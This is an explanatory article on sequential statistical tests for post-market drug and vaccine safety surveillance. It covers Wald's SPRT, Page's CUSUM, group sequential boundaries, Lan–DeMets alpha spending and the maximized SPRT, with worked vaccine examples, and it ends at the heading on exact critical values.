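# Sequential statistical testing for continuous post-market safety monitoring

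## Why repeated checks of safety data raise false alarms

Post-market safety monitoring is the search for harms from a drug, vaccine or other product after a regulator has allowed it onto the market. Much of this work now happens in near real time. Health databases deliver new records every week or month, and analysts test all the data gathered so far. A statistical test designed for a single analysis raises too many false alarms when analysts repeat it, because each repetition adds another chance that random variation will look like harm. Sequential tests account for the repetition. Abraham Wald developed the first in the 1940s, clinical trialists adapted the idea, and vaccine researchers later reworked it to monitor whole populations.

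### Why rare harms escape trials

Most products reach the market after at most a few thousand people have tried them. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) covers 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people who had received a medicine before its approval was 1,787 for ordinary medicines, 333 for rare-disease medicines, and 9,772 for vaccines.

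Studies of this size can miss harms. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains the "rule of three", which says that if none of the *n* people in a study suffers a given harm, the risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*. (At that risk, the chance of seeing no cases is 5%.) The risk could therefore be as high as one in 600 if no cases occur among 1,787 people, or one in 3,300 if none occur among 9,772. Many of the harms that worry regulators are far rarer. Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system damages the nerves, has a background rate of roughly one in 100,000, and *Active Vaccine Safety Surveillance* estimates that detecting a doubling of that rate would take more than 4.7 million subjects.

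The trials of two vaccines against respiratory syncytial virus were too small to measure a rare risk reliably. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), about 22,000 people received Pfizer's Abrysvo in trials and about 16,000 received GlaxoSmithKline's Arexvy. Two Abrysvo recipients and one Arexvy recipient developed Guillain-Barré syndrome or a variant of it. Records from Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, later suggested 9 and 7 extra cases per million doses, respectively. At those rates, the trials would be expected to produce about 0.2 extra cases for Abrysvo and 0.11 for Arexvy, so the cases that occurred could raise a suspicion but hardly confirm it. The FDA required a warning on both labels but said the evidence did not establish causation. *Respiratory syncytial virus vaccination in systemic autoimmune rheumatic diseases* (2026) gives a range of 5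 to 23 extra cases per million doses across later studies.

A trial designed around a single harm can be large enough to detect it. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial that enrolled about 70,000 infants, chiefly to look for a rare bowel obstruction. But trials can also miss harms because they often leave out frail people and because they are short. Bouwman and colleagues mention ingenol mebutate, a skin gel that patients used for at most three days in trials and that left the market in 2020 over an association with skin cancer.

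The search for safety problems continues after approval and involves many analyses. Of 18 vaccine studies that Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, ten tested the data weekly and five monthly.

### The terms, in one example

Suppose that 50,000 people a week receive a new vaccine, and that one person in 100,000 would develop a certain illness in any six-week period without it. Analysts count the cases that appear within six weeks of a dose. Each case is an adverse event, whether or not the vaccine caused it. Every week of vaccination then adds half an event to the expected count, µ, which is the number of events to expect if the vaccine adds no risk. After 20 weeks µ is 10. (The example ignores the lag before cases appear and reach the database.)

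The relative risk, R, is the event rate with the vaccine divided by the rate expected without it. The null hypothesis is that R = 1. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, so the probability of observing exactly *c* events is

P(C = c) = e^(−Rµ) (Rµ)^c / c!

A look is one analysis of all the data accumulated so far. Suppose the analysts plan a single look, at week 20, and agree to raise an alarm if they find 16 or more events. Under the null hypothesis, with 10 events expected, the formula gives a 4.9% chance of 16 or more. This is the false-alarm probability, or alpha, which is the chance of at least one alarm over the whole surveillance period when there is no excess risk. By convention, analysts usually hold it to 5%. If the vaccine doubles the risk, the mean count is 20 and the chance of an alarm, called the power, is 84%. The power depends on the size of the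 excess risk and falls to 43% for R = 1.5.

An alarm means only that a count has crossed a threshold. It can come from chance or from systematic error, such as a poor choice of comparison group, which later sections cover. Gandhi and colleagues cite a shingles vaccine for which early surveillance indicated a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, but the elevation did not last as more data came in.

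### How the false alarms add up

The plan above has an obvious defect, because if the vaccine doubles the risk, nobody will find out for 20 weeks. And if there are 15 events at week 20, the analysts will surely want to check again.

Suppose they do so at week 40, when µ is 20, and again use a threshold suited to a single look, this time 29 events, which chance alone produces 3.4% of the time. The probability of a false alarm over both looks is now 6.7%, well above the 4.9% of the original plan. It is less than the sum of the two chances, 8.3%, because both looks include the first 20 weeks of data, and a chance excess of events in those weeks tends to push both counts past their thresholds.

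The chance of a false alarm rises with the number of looks at the data. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe tabulated this effect in 1969 for several kinds of data. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gave the figures for equally spaced looks at normally distributed measurements, along with the stricter significance level each look must meet to keep the overall probability of a false alarm at 5%. Simple division gives the last column below.

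| Number of looks | False-alarm probability if each look uses 5% | Level per look that keeps 5% overall | 5% divided by the number of looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% | 1% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% | 0.25% |

Without correction, the probability of a false alarm is 37% after 100 looks, or about two years of weekly analyses, and 53% after 1,000. McPherson's short 1974 note for clinicians gives closely matching figures. Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* that he put the probability at nearly 20% for ten uncorrected looks and gave a significance level of 1.07% per look as the remedy.

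Repeated checks raise the false alarm rate more slowly when counts are small. For a yes-or-no outcome tested after every observation, *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives a rate of 5.5% after 10 looks and 10.7% after 20, against 19.4% and 24.8% for normal data. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014), a simulation of the 1969 table for such outcomes, gave similar rates of 5.7% and 10.0%. The rate starts low because the first five tests cannot reach significance at the 5% level. Even five identical results in a row have a two-sided probability of 6.25%. This gives some early protection when monitoring a rare event, but the yes-or-no rate reaches 22.7% by the hundredth look.

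If the looks never end, a false alarm is certain. The average event rate settles down as data accumulate, but the threshold for an alarm tightens at the same pace. The test statistic is the gap between observed and expected counts, measured in standard deviations, and it keeps fluctuating no matter how much data accumulate. Its value at week 40 has a correlation of 0.71 with its value at week 20, but only 0.1 with its value at week 4,000. Looks that far apart are nearly independent, so each brings roughly a new 5% chance of a false alarm, and an endless series contains infinitely many such looks.

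Repeated checks also raise false alarms under Bayesian stopping rules. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a trial that stops once the probability that the treatment works exceeds 97.5%. With 20 looks, the trial wrongly stopped for effectiveness about 13.5% of the time when the treatment was useless. To bring that down to 2.5%, they had to raise the threshold to about 99.8%.

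### Dividing alpha by the number of looks

The simplest correction is to test at a level of 5%/*k* at each of *k* looks. This never lets the overall false-alarm probability exceed 5%, because the chance that at least one of several things happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. But the sum counts a chance result twice if it crosses the threshold at two looks, so the true false-alarm probability is below 5% and the test loses power unnecessarily. The table shows that with 20 looks, each could use a level three times as high.

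In the vaccine example, dividing alpha equally among two years of weekly looks gives each look a level of 0.048%. At week 20, the analysts would then need 23 events for an alarm instead of 16. If the vaccine doubled the risk, the chance of having enough events at that look would fall from 84% to 28%, though earlier and later looks could also raise an alarm. If monitoring has no planned end, each look's equal share of alpha is zero, so no alarm can ever occur. Most of the methods in the following sections set thresholds that account for how much data the looks share.

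### Power, delay and sample size

Repeated looks involve a trade-off even when the threshold is calculated exactly. For a given alpha, *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) describes this trade-off as one between power, the average time to an alarm when one occurs, and the final sample size when none does. The average time to an alarm is the detection delay if the excess risk began at launch. The final sample size depends on the surveillance limit, T, which is the expected count at which monitoring stops.

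*Sequential and SequentialDesign* (Maro, Fireman and colleagues, 2018) quantifies the trade-off for a comparison of two drugs. All four designs below have a 90% chance of detecting a doubled risk and an alpha of 5%. The figures count events in both groups combined.

| Design | Events needed if no alarm occurs | Average events at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | 78 | 78 |
| Two tests | 84 | 57.5 |
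| Four tests | 92 | 50.4 |
| Continuous testing | 112 | 44.2 |

Continuous testing needs 44% more data to clear a safe drug and, on average, 43% less to catch a harmful one.

The relative importance of statistical power, detection delay and final sample size differs between clinical trials and post-market monitoring. In a trial, Kulldorff and Silva argue, recruiting patients is expensive and a slightly late discovery affects only the fairly small number of people enrolled, so investigators care most about power and final sample size. After approval, the data arrive anyway and a few more months of monitoring cost little, but a delay affects everyone using the product, most of whom are outside the surveillance system. If a vaccine doubles the risk of an adverse event and the monitored group is a twentieth of all recipients, every week of delay means ten extra cases nationwide. Kulldorff and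 Silva therefore rank power first, delay second and final sample size a distant third.

Their calculations, converted to weeks for the running example, support this. The single look at week 20 has 84% power to detect a doubled risk. Continuous monitoring over the same 20 weeks has only 69% power, but its alarms come after about 8 weeks on average. Extending the limit to 40 weeks raises the power to 92%, with an average of 14 weeks to the alarm. The longer sequential design therefore has more power than the single look and raises the alarm sooner on average, but it requires another 20 weeks of monitoring if the vaccine is harmless.

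A higher limit requires a higher threshold, but this delays detection only slightly. Quadrupling T from 50 to 200 expected events lengthens the average delay in detecting a doubled risk from about 18 weeks to 19. The argument for a higher limit is weaker where more time brings no more data, as with an influenza vaccine, which has only one season. In a UK pilot that Maro and colleagues include, around half a million older people were vaccinated each year. The power to detect a doubled risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome within a season was between 23% and 33%, and no choice of T could have raised it much.

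Silva and Kulldorff (2015), in *Continuous versus group sequential analysis*, conclude that surveillance systems should obtain data as often as they can and test whenever new data arrive. For a fixed maximum length of surveillance, T, testing less often always gives more power, but it can delay detection. If a vaccine quadruples the risk, continuous monitoring with a 40-week limit detects the increase in about 3 weeks on average, while waiting until week 20 to test delays detection until then. Kulldorff and Silva find that both plans have practically 100% power. Frequent testing raises the false alarm rate only when the threshold does not account for the repeated tests.

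### An excess since launch, or a change since then

All the calculations so far test whether the product has carried an excess risk since launch. In Kulldorff and Silva's hypotheses, the mean count is µ under the null and Rµ under the alternative, with a single R that applies from the first dose onward. That is usually a reasonable assumption for a vaccine of fixed composition.

A test based on cumulative counts works much less well when the risk changes over time. Suppose the example vaccine is harmless for a year, with 26 events against 26 expected, and then a manufacturing fault doubles the risk. Ten weeks later the totals are 36 observed and 31 expected, and chance alone would produce at least 36 events about one time in five. Including the harmless year dilutes the evidence from the last ten weeks, which had 10 events against 5 expected, a result that chance would match or exceed about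 3% of the time. If counts ran exactly at their averages, the test that Kulldorff and Silva tabulate, with a limit of 100 expected events, would raise an alarm about 20 weeks after a doubling that began at launch, but about 41 weeks after one that began a year later.

Testing only the weeks since a fault began would help, but analysts don't know when it began, and trying every possible starting date is another form of repeated testing. Methods for detecting a change at an unknown time are designed for this problem, and they may also use a different baseline. A test of R = 1 will eventually signal for a drug with a steady and accepted relative risk of 1.3, while a change detector that compares the drug with its own past should not signal until that risk changes.

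The two questions also require different measures of error. Surveillance with a fixed limit can hold the chance of any false alarm to 5%. A monitor that runs indefinitely, and must react as quickly to a change in its tenth year as in its first, needs a threshold low enough that chance variation will eventually cross it and raise a false alarm. Its designers choose how rarely this happens, as measured by the average run length, the mean time to a false alarm.

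## Sequential tests before vaccine surveillance, 1943–1983

Abraham Wald developed the first sequential test in 1943 for inspecting military supplies. It did not require analyses to be scheduled in advance. The US government restricted the work until Wald published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Over the next four decades, factory statisticians and then clinical trialists adapted the idea to their own problems.

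### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald's test compares two exact hypotheses. In safety monitoring they are R = 1 and R = r, where r is an excess risk that the analysts choose in advance, such as 2. As data arrive, the analysts keep updating the likelihood ratio:

Λ = P(data so far, if R = r) / P(data so far, if R = 1)

They raise an alarm if Λ reaches an upper boundary A, declare the product safe if it falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise carry on. Wald set the boundaries at

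A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α)

where α is the false-alarm probability and β is the chance of declaring a product safe when its relative risk is really r. The power is therefore 1 − β.

Every run of data that ends in an alarm is at least A times as probable under the excess risk as under the null hypothesis, because that is the condition for an alarm. Adding up the probabilities of all such runs shows that the power is at least A times the false-alarm probability. Since power cannot exceed 1, the false-alarm probability cannot exceed 1/A. The same argument, applied to the runs that end at B, limits the chance of a wrong "safe" verdict. These limits hold however many times the analysts look at the data, so the test needs no correction for repeated looks.

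With α = 5% and β = 10%, A is 18 and B is about 0.105. These thresholds guarantee a false-alarm probability of at most 1/18, or 5.6%, slightly above the 5% target. But the two actual error rates cannot sum to more than α + β, and in practice the false-alarm probability usually falls below its target because Λ tends to overshoot A.

For Poisson counts the likelihood ratio is simple. With c events observed and µ expected, most of the formula cancels and the logarithm of Λ is

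c ln r − (r − 1)µ

For r = 2, the log-likelihood ratio is c ln 2 − µ, so each observed event adds 0.69 and each expected event subtracts 1. The test raises an alarm if the ratio reaches ln 18 = 2.89 and gives a "safe" verdict if it falls to −2.25.

In the running example, where the expected count grows by half an event a week, five events in the first week would raise an alarm. At week 10, 12 events would raise an alarm, and 3 or fewer would give a "safe" verdict. At week 20, the thresholds are 19 and 11. The test takes about 13 weeks on average to reach a verdict, whether the vaccine doubles the risk or is harmless, and its false-alarm probability is about 4%. A single test with an alpha of 5% and 90% power would need 25 weeks.

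In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average of any test with error rates no higher than its own, whether the null hypothesis or the alternative is true. The result covers only the average number of observations at those two values of R. An individual run can last much longer, and the test has no maximum length.

Peter Armitage and others adapted Wald's approach to clinical trials in the 1950s, but its use in safety monitoring came much later. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Sequential probability ratio test*, David Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied it to the records of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered his patients, and found that it could have helped to identify him well before he was caught. Suling and Pigeot (2012), in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, describe an early use on vaccines.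 Davis and colleagues ran the test on the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network of health records, to look for intussusception, a bowel obstruction in infants, after rotavirus vaccination. It raised an alarm after 2,589 doses. Researchers already knew of that risk, so the alarm served as a check on the method.

### When the true risk is smaller than the chosen one

Wald's test can miss a real harm if r, the relative risk under the alternative hypothesis, is set too high. If the true relative risk is R, the log-likelihood ratio for r = 2 changes on average by R ln 2 − 1 for each expected event, which is positive only if R is above 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. If R is between 1 and 1.44, the statistic drifts towards accepting the null hypothesis of no increased risk, even though the product is causing harm.

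If a vaccine raises the risk by 30%, for example, a test designed to detect a doubling would declare it safe about three times in four. That result is right in the sense that the data fit R = 1 better than R = 2. But the regulator wanted to know whether the vaccine causes harm, and a 30% increase in a common illness could affect more people than a doubling of a rare one.

Analysts can choose a smaller r to detect smaller increases in risk. The break-even relative risk is (r − 1)/ln r, or about 1.10 for r = 1.2, so a test designed for r = 1.2 drifts toward an alarm if the vaccine raises the risk by 30%. However, it gives each event much less weight and takes about 36 weeks on average to raise an alarm if the vaccine doubles the risk.

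Suling and Pigeot consider the test of limited practical value for an unknown drug risk, partly for this reason and partly because it requires knowing the expected count in advance. The maximized version, which vaccine researchers developed in the 2000s, does not require choosing r.

The lower boundary also suits vaccine monitoring poorly. Crossing it ends the test with a verdict of "safe", which works for a factory inspector, who can accept a batch and move on to the next. But a vaccine stays in use after that verdict, and a test that has stopped can't detect a later change in its risk.

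### Page's cumulative sum

Removing the lower boundary keeps the monitoring going, but the test can still be slow to detect a late change. In the earlier example of a vaccine whose risk doubles after a harmless year, the log-likelihood ratio is about −8 at the end of that year. The doubled risk raises it by only 0.19 a week, so it would take about 56 weeks to reach 2.89. Most of that time goes into offsetting the ratio's fall during the harmless year.

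E. S. Page, a British statistician working on industrial inspection, published a remedy in 1954. His cumulative sum, often shortened to CUSUM, adds up the same evidence but never lets the total fall below zero:

S = max(0, S + new evidence)

For r = 2, the new evidence is ln 2 for each new event minus the newly expected count. An alarm occurs when S reaches a threshold h. A long harmless period leaves S near zero, so it does not offset later evidence of harm. S always equals the largest log-likelihood ratio across all possible starting dates for the excess risk, including today, so the rule can detect an excess that starts at an unknown time without a separate test for each date.

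Like any monitor that runs indefinitely, this one will eventually raise a false alarm, so its error is measured by the average run length. The figures below are for the running example, with S updated as cases arrive.

| Threshold h | Mean time to a false alarm | Mean delay in detecting a doubled risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 years | 12 weeks |
| 4 | 8 years | 17 weeks |
| 5 | 23 years | 22 weeks |

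Each one-unit increase in the threshold nearly triples the time between false alarms and adds only about five weeks to the detection delay. The detection delay is about the same whether the fault begins in the first year or the tenth.

An average run length of eight years means roughly a 12% chance of a false alarm in any one year. An agency that monitored 100 harmless products this way would have to investigate about 12 false alarms annually. This is much weaker protection against false alarms than limiting the chance of one to 5% over the whole surveillance period.

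The cumulative sum also depends somewhat on r. At R = 1.3 the evidence still drifts downwards on average, and only the floor at zero keeps S close enough to reach the threshold. With h = 4, the alarm takes about 85 weeks, which is slow but still far better than a permanent "safe" verdict.

### Boundaries for a few planned looks

In clinical trials, an independent board usually reviews the data a few times, and the budget limits how many patients can enrol. A test with no maximum length suits neither condition, so in the 1970s statisticians developed group sequential designs, which fix a maximum sample size and test the accumulated data at a small number of looks.

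These designs usually use a standardized difference, z, the gap between the groups in standard deviations. If there is no effect, z follows a standard normal distribution at each look, and a single two-sided test at 5% has a critical value of 1.96. If two looks occur after fractions s and t of the planned data, with s < t, the correlation between their z values is √(s/t). A computer can use these correlations to find boundaries that make the overall false-alarm probability exactly 5%.

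Stuart Pocock's 1977 design uses the same critical value at every look. For five equally spaced looks it is 2.41, which corresponds to the 1.58% level per look given earlier. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls. At look k of five, the critical value is 2.04 × √(5/k), which gives 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. The first look can stop the trial only if chance alone would produce a difference that large no more than about five times in a million. The last look is close to an ordinary test at the 4% level.

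O'Brien and Fleming's design suits a trial of whether a treatment works. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, point out that early estimates are unstable, so a strict early boundary helps prevent a trial from stopping because of a chance result, and it barely changes the final test. They also describe a simpler rule, usually credited to Richard Peto, that uses a significance level of 0.1% at every interim look and 5% at the end.

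The choice of boundary can decide when a trial ends. Ciolino and colleagues cite a Brazilian trial of thrombectomy, or mechanical clot removal, in stroke patients. The investigators planned looks at 25%, 50% and 75% of the data and a final analysis, and their first boundary was a one-sided level of 1.25%. The trial crossed it at the first look with p = 0.004, after 174 of the planned 690 patients had completed follow-up. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary for four looks starts at z = 4.05, or a two-sided level of about 0.005%, so the trial would have continued under that design. The odds ratio in favour of thrombectomy changed little, from 2.24 at the first look to 2.28 in the final report, which included the remaining enrolled patients.

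### Spending alpha

Both designs require the trialists to fix the number of looks in advance, but a board may want to meet more often than planned when a worrying trend appears, and slow recruitment can lengthen a trial. Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, solved this by fixing how fast a trial may use up its false-alarm probability instead of the number of looks.

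Their spending function, α\*(t), gives the total false-alarm probability the trial may use by the time a fraction t of the planned data has arrived. It rises from 0 at the start to α at the end. At the first look, the analysts find the critical value that the test statistic would exceed with probability α\*(t₁) if the treatment had no effect. At the second, they set the critical value so that, again assuming no effect, the chance of crossing a boundary for the first time at that look is α\*(t₂) − α\*(t₁), and so on. Each boundary depends only on the looks so far, so the board can add or move later looks, but the trialists must choose the function before they see the data.

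Lan and DeMets discuss three functions:

- O'Brien–Fleming type: α\*(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)
- Pocock type: α\*(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t)
- Uniform: α\*(t) = αt

In the first formula, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2. The formula follows from the symmetry of Brownian motion, the continuous random path that the accumulating data resemble. Once such a path touches a fixed level, it is equally likely to be above or below that level at any later time, so the chance that it has touched the level by time t is twice the chance that it is above the level at time t.

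The table gives their critical values for five equally spaced looks at a one-sided alpha of 2.5% (two-sided 5%). The brackets show the share of alpha used by each look, calculated from the formulas.

| Data so far | O'Brien–Fleming | O'Brien–Fleming type | Pocock | Pocock type | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.56 | 4.90 (under 0.01%) | 2.41 | 2.44 (30%) | 2.58 (20%) |
| 40% | 3.23 | 3.35 (1.6%) | 2.41 | 2.43 (52%) | 2.49 (40%) |
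| 60% | 2.63 | 2.68 (15%) | 2.41 | 2.41 (71%) | 2.41 (60%) |
| 80% | 2.28 | 2.29 (49%) | 2.41 | 2.40 (86%) | 2.34 (80%) |
| 100% | 2.04 | 2.03 (100%) | 2.41 | 2.39 (100%) | 2.28 (100%) |

A software manual, *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* (1996), works through data from the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 people who had recently had a heart attack. The trial's board met six times at uneven intervals, 11, 16, 21, 28, 34 and 40 months into a planned 48. The z statistics at those meetings were 1.68, 2.24, 2.37, 2.30, 2.34 and 2.82. The second value would have crossed the uncorrected boundary of 1.96. When the allowed false-positive probability was spread evenly over calendar time, the boundaries were 2.53, 2.61, 2.57, 2.47, 2.43 and 2.38, and only the sixth value, in October 1981, crossed. The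 trial stopped then, although its board had not used exactly this method.

In this example, it is also unclear what t should measure. The designers expected 628 deaths by the end of the trial, but a later estimate put the total at around 400. By the sixth meeting, 83% of the planned time had passed, but only 51% of the 628 expected deaths had occurred. Using 51% for t raises the boundary from 2.38 to 2.54. The trial's result crosses both boundaries, but a weaker result might have crossed only the lower one.

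### Which shape suits safety monitoring

A safety monitor has good reason to spend alpha early, because each week of delay exposes more people. Suppose the analysts in the vaccine example look every eight weeks for 40 weeks, with a one-sided alpha of 5%, and expect 4 events by the first look if the vaccine doesn't raise the risk. An alarm at that look requires 10 events under Pocock-type spending and 16 under O'Brien–Fleming-type spending. If the vaccine doubles the risk, the chance of an alarm at that look is 28% under Pocock-type spending and under 1% with O'Brien–Fleming-type spending. If it quadruples the risk, the chances are 96% and 53%.

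O'Brien–Fleming spending has the advantage at the end. For five looks at this alpha, the final critical values in Lan and DeMets are 1.74 for the O'Brien–Fleming type and 2.07 for the Pocock type. A Pocock design therefore needs a larger maximum sample to reach the same power:

- *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) designs a trial with ten looks and 80% power to detect a 30% reduction in the event rate. It needs up to 205 events with O'Brien–Fleming spending and 245 with Pocock spending.
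- *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials*, a reanalysis of a myeloma trial, requires 702 patients with the first and 838 with the second.

An increase of about 20% in final sample size is a serious drawback in a trial but a minor one in post-market monitoring, where Kulldorff and Silva rank final sample size last in importance.

The average sample size matters more for detection delay, and recent comparisons favour early spending by widely varying margins. Ham, Jasin and Zhao (2026), in *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, searched by computer for the boundaries that minimize the average sample size when the effect is real. They simulated a test of at most 100 observations, with a one-sided alpha of 5% and an effect of half a standard deviation.

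| Average observations used | 3 looks | 5 looks | 7 looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized boundaries | 38.2 | 30.2 | 28.5 |
| Pocock spending | 40.1 | 33.1 | 30.8 |
| Uniform spending | 41.4 | 34.8 | 32.5 |
| O'Brien–Fleming spending | 50.2 | 45.2 | 42.2 |

The optimized design spends alpha even faster than Pocock's. With three looks, it spends 4.49 of its 5 percentage points of alpha at the first look, compared with 2.26 under Pocock spending.

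But the simulated effect is too large to show how much power is lost by spending early. With all 100 observations, the expected z is 5, so every design is almost certain to detect the effect by the last look, and Ham and colleagues set no requirement for power. If the effect were weak enough that a single final test would detect it 80% of the time, a design that spends 4.49 points at the first of three looks and the rest at the last would detect it only about 64% of the time. That design would raise an alarm at the first look 40% of the time, compared with 29% for Pocock-type spending and 4% for the O'Brien–Fleming type.

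Real data give smaller savings. Ham and colleagues replayed a trial of electronic alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, using 3,200 patients, eight looks and 2,000 random orderings of the patients. Their boundaries needed 2,491 patients on average, 7% fewer than the 2,666 needed with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. The simulation had suggested a saving of 24% to 33%. Held, Balabdaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs*, simulated one interim look, after two-thirds of the data, in each of 2,738 animal experiments. The mean sample size fell from 22.5 animals to 21.4 with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries and 21.1 with Pocock's. Pocock's boundaries stopped more experiments early (20.1% against 15.7%) but gave slightly fewer significant results overall (26.3% against 27.4%). The two boundary shapes can hardly differ with a single late look,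 because there is little early alpha to spend.

Post-market surveillance can resemble either situation. If the limit is 100 expected events and the product doubles the risk, the expected excess is ten standard deviations, and spending alpha early barely reduces power. If the product raises the risk by 20%, the excess is only two standard deviations, and spending alpha on the first few looks noticeably reduces the power to detect it at later ones.

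Lan and DeMets note that a constant boundary like Pocock's cannot work if continuous testing starts at the very first moment, because random variation is then certain to cross it, however high it is. Analysts therefore have to wait for some data first. Calculations in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, which use the maximized version of Wald's test, suggest that a short wait can also reduce the average time to an alarm. For R = 1.5 and a limit of 100 expected events, the average falls from 29.9 expected events to 27.2 if no alarm is allowed before 3 expected events, and to 27.4 if none is allowed before 10. However, if analysts adjust the limit to keep the power to detect a doubled risk constant, less waiting gives earlier alarms on average.

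Of these shapes, moderately early spending, such as Pocock's or uniform spending, therefore seems best for safety work, with a longer surveillance limit to recover the lost power. O'Brien and Fleming's shape is hard to justify unless early data are unreliable for some other reason. This is broadly consistent with practice, as *Online Causal Inference with Application to Near Real-Time Post-Market Vaccine Safety Surveillance* (2021) describes Pocock's as the most commonly used boundary function for safety monitoring.

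All of these designs still need a planned end, which restricts their use but also increases their power. With 20 planned looks, Sokolova and Sokolov found 86.1% power for an O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary and 72.3% for an e-process, a newer type of test that needs no planned end.

### A safety boundary in a rotavirus trial

A trial can use different stopping boundaries for harm and benefit. Under a symmetrical O'Brien–Fleming design with five looks, stopping for harm at the first look would require a result 4.56 standard deviations in the harmful direction, and few monitoring boards would wait for evidence that strong. Lan and DeMets recommended asymmetric boundaries for placebo-controlled trials because investigators need to protect patients from a toxic treatment but have no interest in proving that it is harmful.

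The Rotavirus Efficacy and Safety Trial (REST), the study of about 70,000 infants mentioned earlier, used a strong form of this asymmetry. An earlier rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, had left the US market in 1999 after causing about one extra case of intussusception per 10,000 recipients. REST was designed to stop quickly if the new vaccine caused a similar harm. For each confirmed case, a monitoring board learned whether the infant had received vaccine or placebo and plotted the case against two boundaries, one for the 42 days after a dose and one for the first 7.

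Heyse and colleagues explain that these boundaries were deliberately not corrected for repeated looks at the data. The board could recommend stopping as soon as the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk lay entirely above 1. Under the 42-day boundary, six cases in the vaccine group and none in the placebo group would have been enough, because six cases would all fall in the vaccine group by chance only 1.6% of the time.

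Two uncorrected boundaries, checked after every case, stopped the trial of a harmless vaccine in only 6% of simulations. The designers expected eight cases among the first 60,000 infants, so there were few looks, and few splits of cases between the groups could cross a boundary. The boundaries would almost certainly have stopped the trial if the relative risk was 6 or more, and had an 85% to 91% chance of stopping it if the vaccine had RotaShield's pattern of risk.

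Clearing the vaccine was harder. At the end of the trial, the upper limit of the confidence interval for the relative risk had to be 10 or less. The trial would enrol 60,000 infants and then add groups of 10,000, up to a total of 100,000, until it met this criterion. It needed one extra group. According to Heyse and colleagues, a conventional fixed-sample design would have required about 85,000 infants.

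## The maximized sequential probability ratio test, 2000–2017

The designers of REST knew which harm to look for and roughly how large it might be. Analysts who monitor a new vaccine after approval may suspect particular harms, but they seldom know how large a risk to expect. In the United States, the Vaccine Safety Datalink did much of this monitoring. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up the network in 1990 with four health plans and later expanded it to ten, with over nine million members.

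Two episodes created pressure for faster detection. More than 500,000 infants received RotaShield before its withdrawal, and the painkiller rofecoxib stayed on the market until 2004, although some researchers argued its heart risks had been visible up to four years earlier. Davis (2013) gives an insider's account of the network's response in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*. In 2003 its researchers analyzed old records as if they had arrived weekly, and in 2005 they began routine monitoring. Each plan sent a small weekly file of counts by age and sex, such as the number of people vaccinated and the number who then developed each illness.

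### Opposite verdicts on the same vaccine

The network first used Wald's test, so its analysts had to choose r in advance. For one new childhood vaccine they had little evidence to guide that choice, and they ran the test with both r = 1.2 and r = 2. One test raised an alarm and the other found no increase in risk.

Davis explains that this can happen when the true relative risk is about 1.2. Suppose such a vaccine has produced 185 cases against 154 expected. The log-likelihood ratio for r = 1.2 is then about 2.9, enough for an alarm. For r = 2 it is about −26, far below the boundary for a "safe" verdict. (Davis first reports the two verdicts the other way round, but data strong enough to raise an alarm for r = 2 would also favour r = 1.2 over no excess.)

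A surveillance system was hard to defend if its conclusions depended on a guess. Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician working with the network, replaced the guess with an estimate from the data. His maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT) compares R = 1 with every larger value of R at once.

### The statistic

For a fixed r, the log-likelihood ratio for Poisson counts is c ln r − (r − 1)µ, where c is the observed count and µ the expected one. The maximized test uses whichever r above 1 makes this largest. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives c/r − µ = 0, so the best value is r = c/µ, the observed relative risk. Substituting it back gives

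LLR = (µ − c) + c ln(c/µ)

when c exceeds µ. If c is at or below µ, no value of r above 1 fits better than r = 1, and the statistic is zero.

An alarm occurs when the statistic reaches a critical value. The test has no lower boundary, so monitoring continues until an alarm or until µ reaches the surveillance limit, T. Analysts choose only alpha and T.

Wald's formula for the threshold does not work for the maximized test. His proof adds up the probabilities of all the runs that end in an alarm, calculated under one chosen excess risk, and relies on the sum being at most 1. In the maximized test, the fitted risk differs from run to run, so the sum can exceed 1. Surveillance must also have a limit, because with large counts the test statistic is close to half the square of z, which would eventually pass any fixed threshold if the looks never ended, even without any excess risk.

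### Exact critical values

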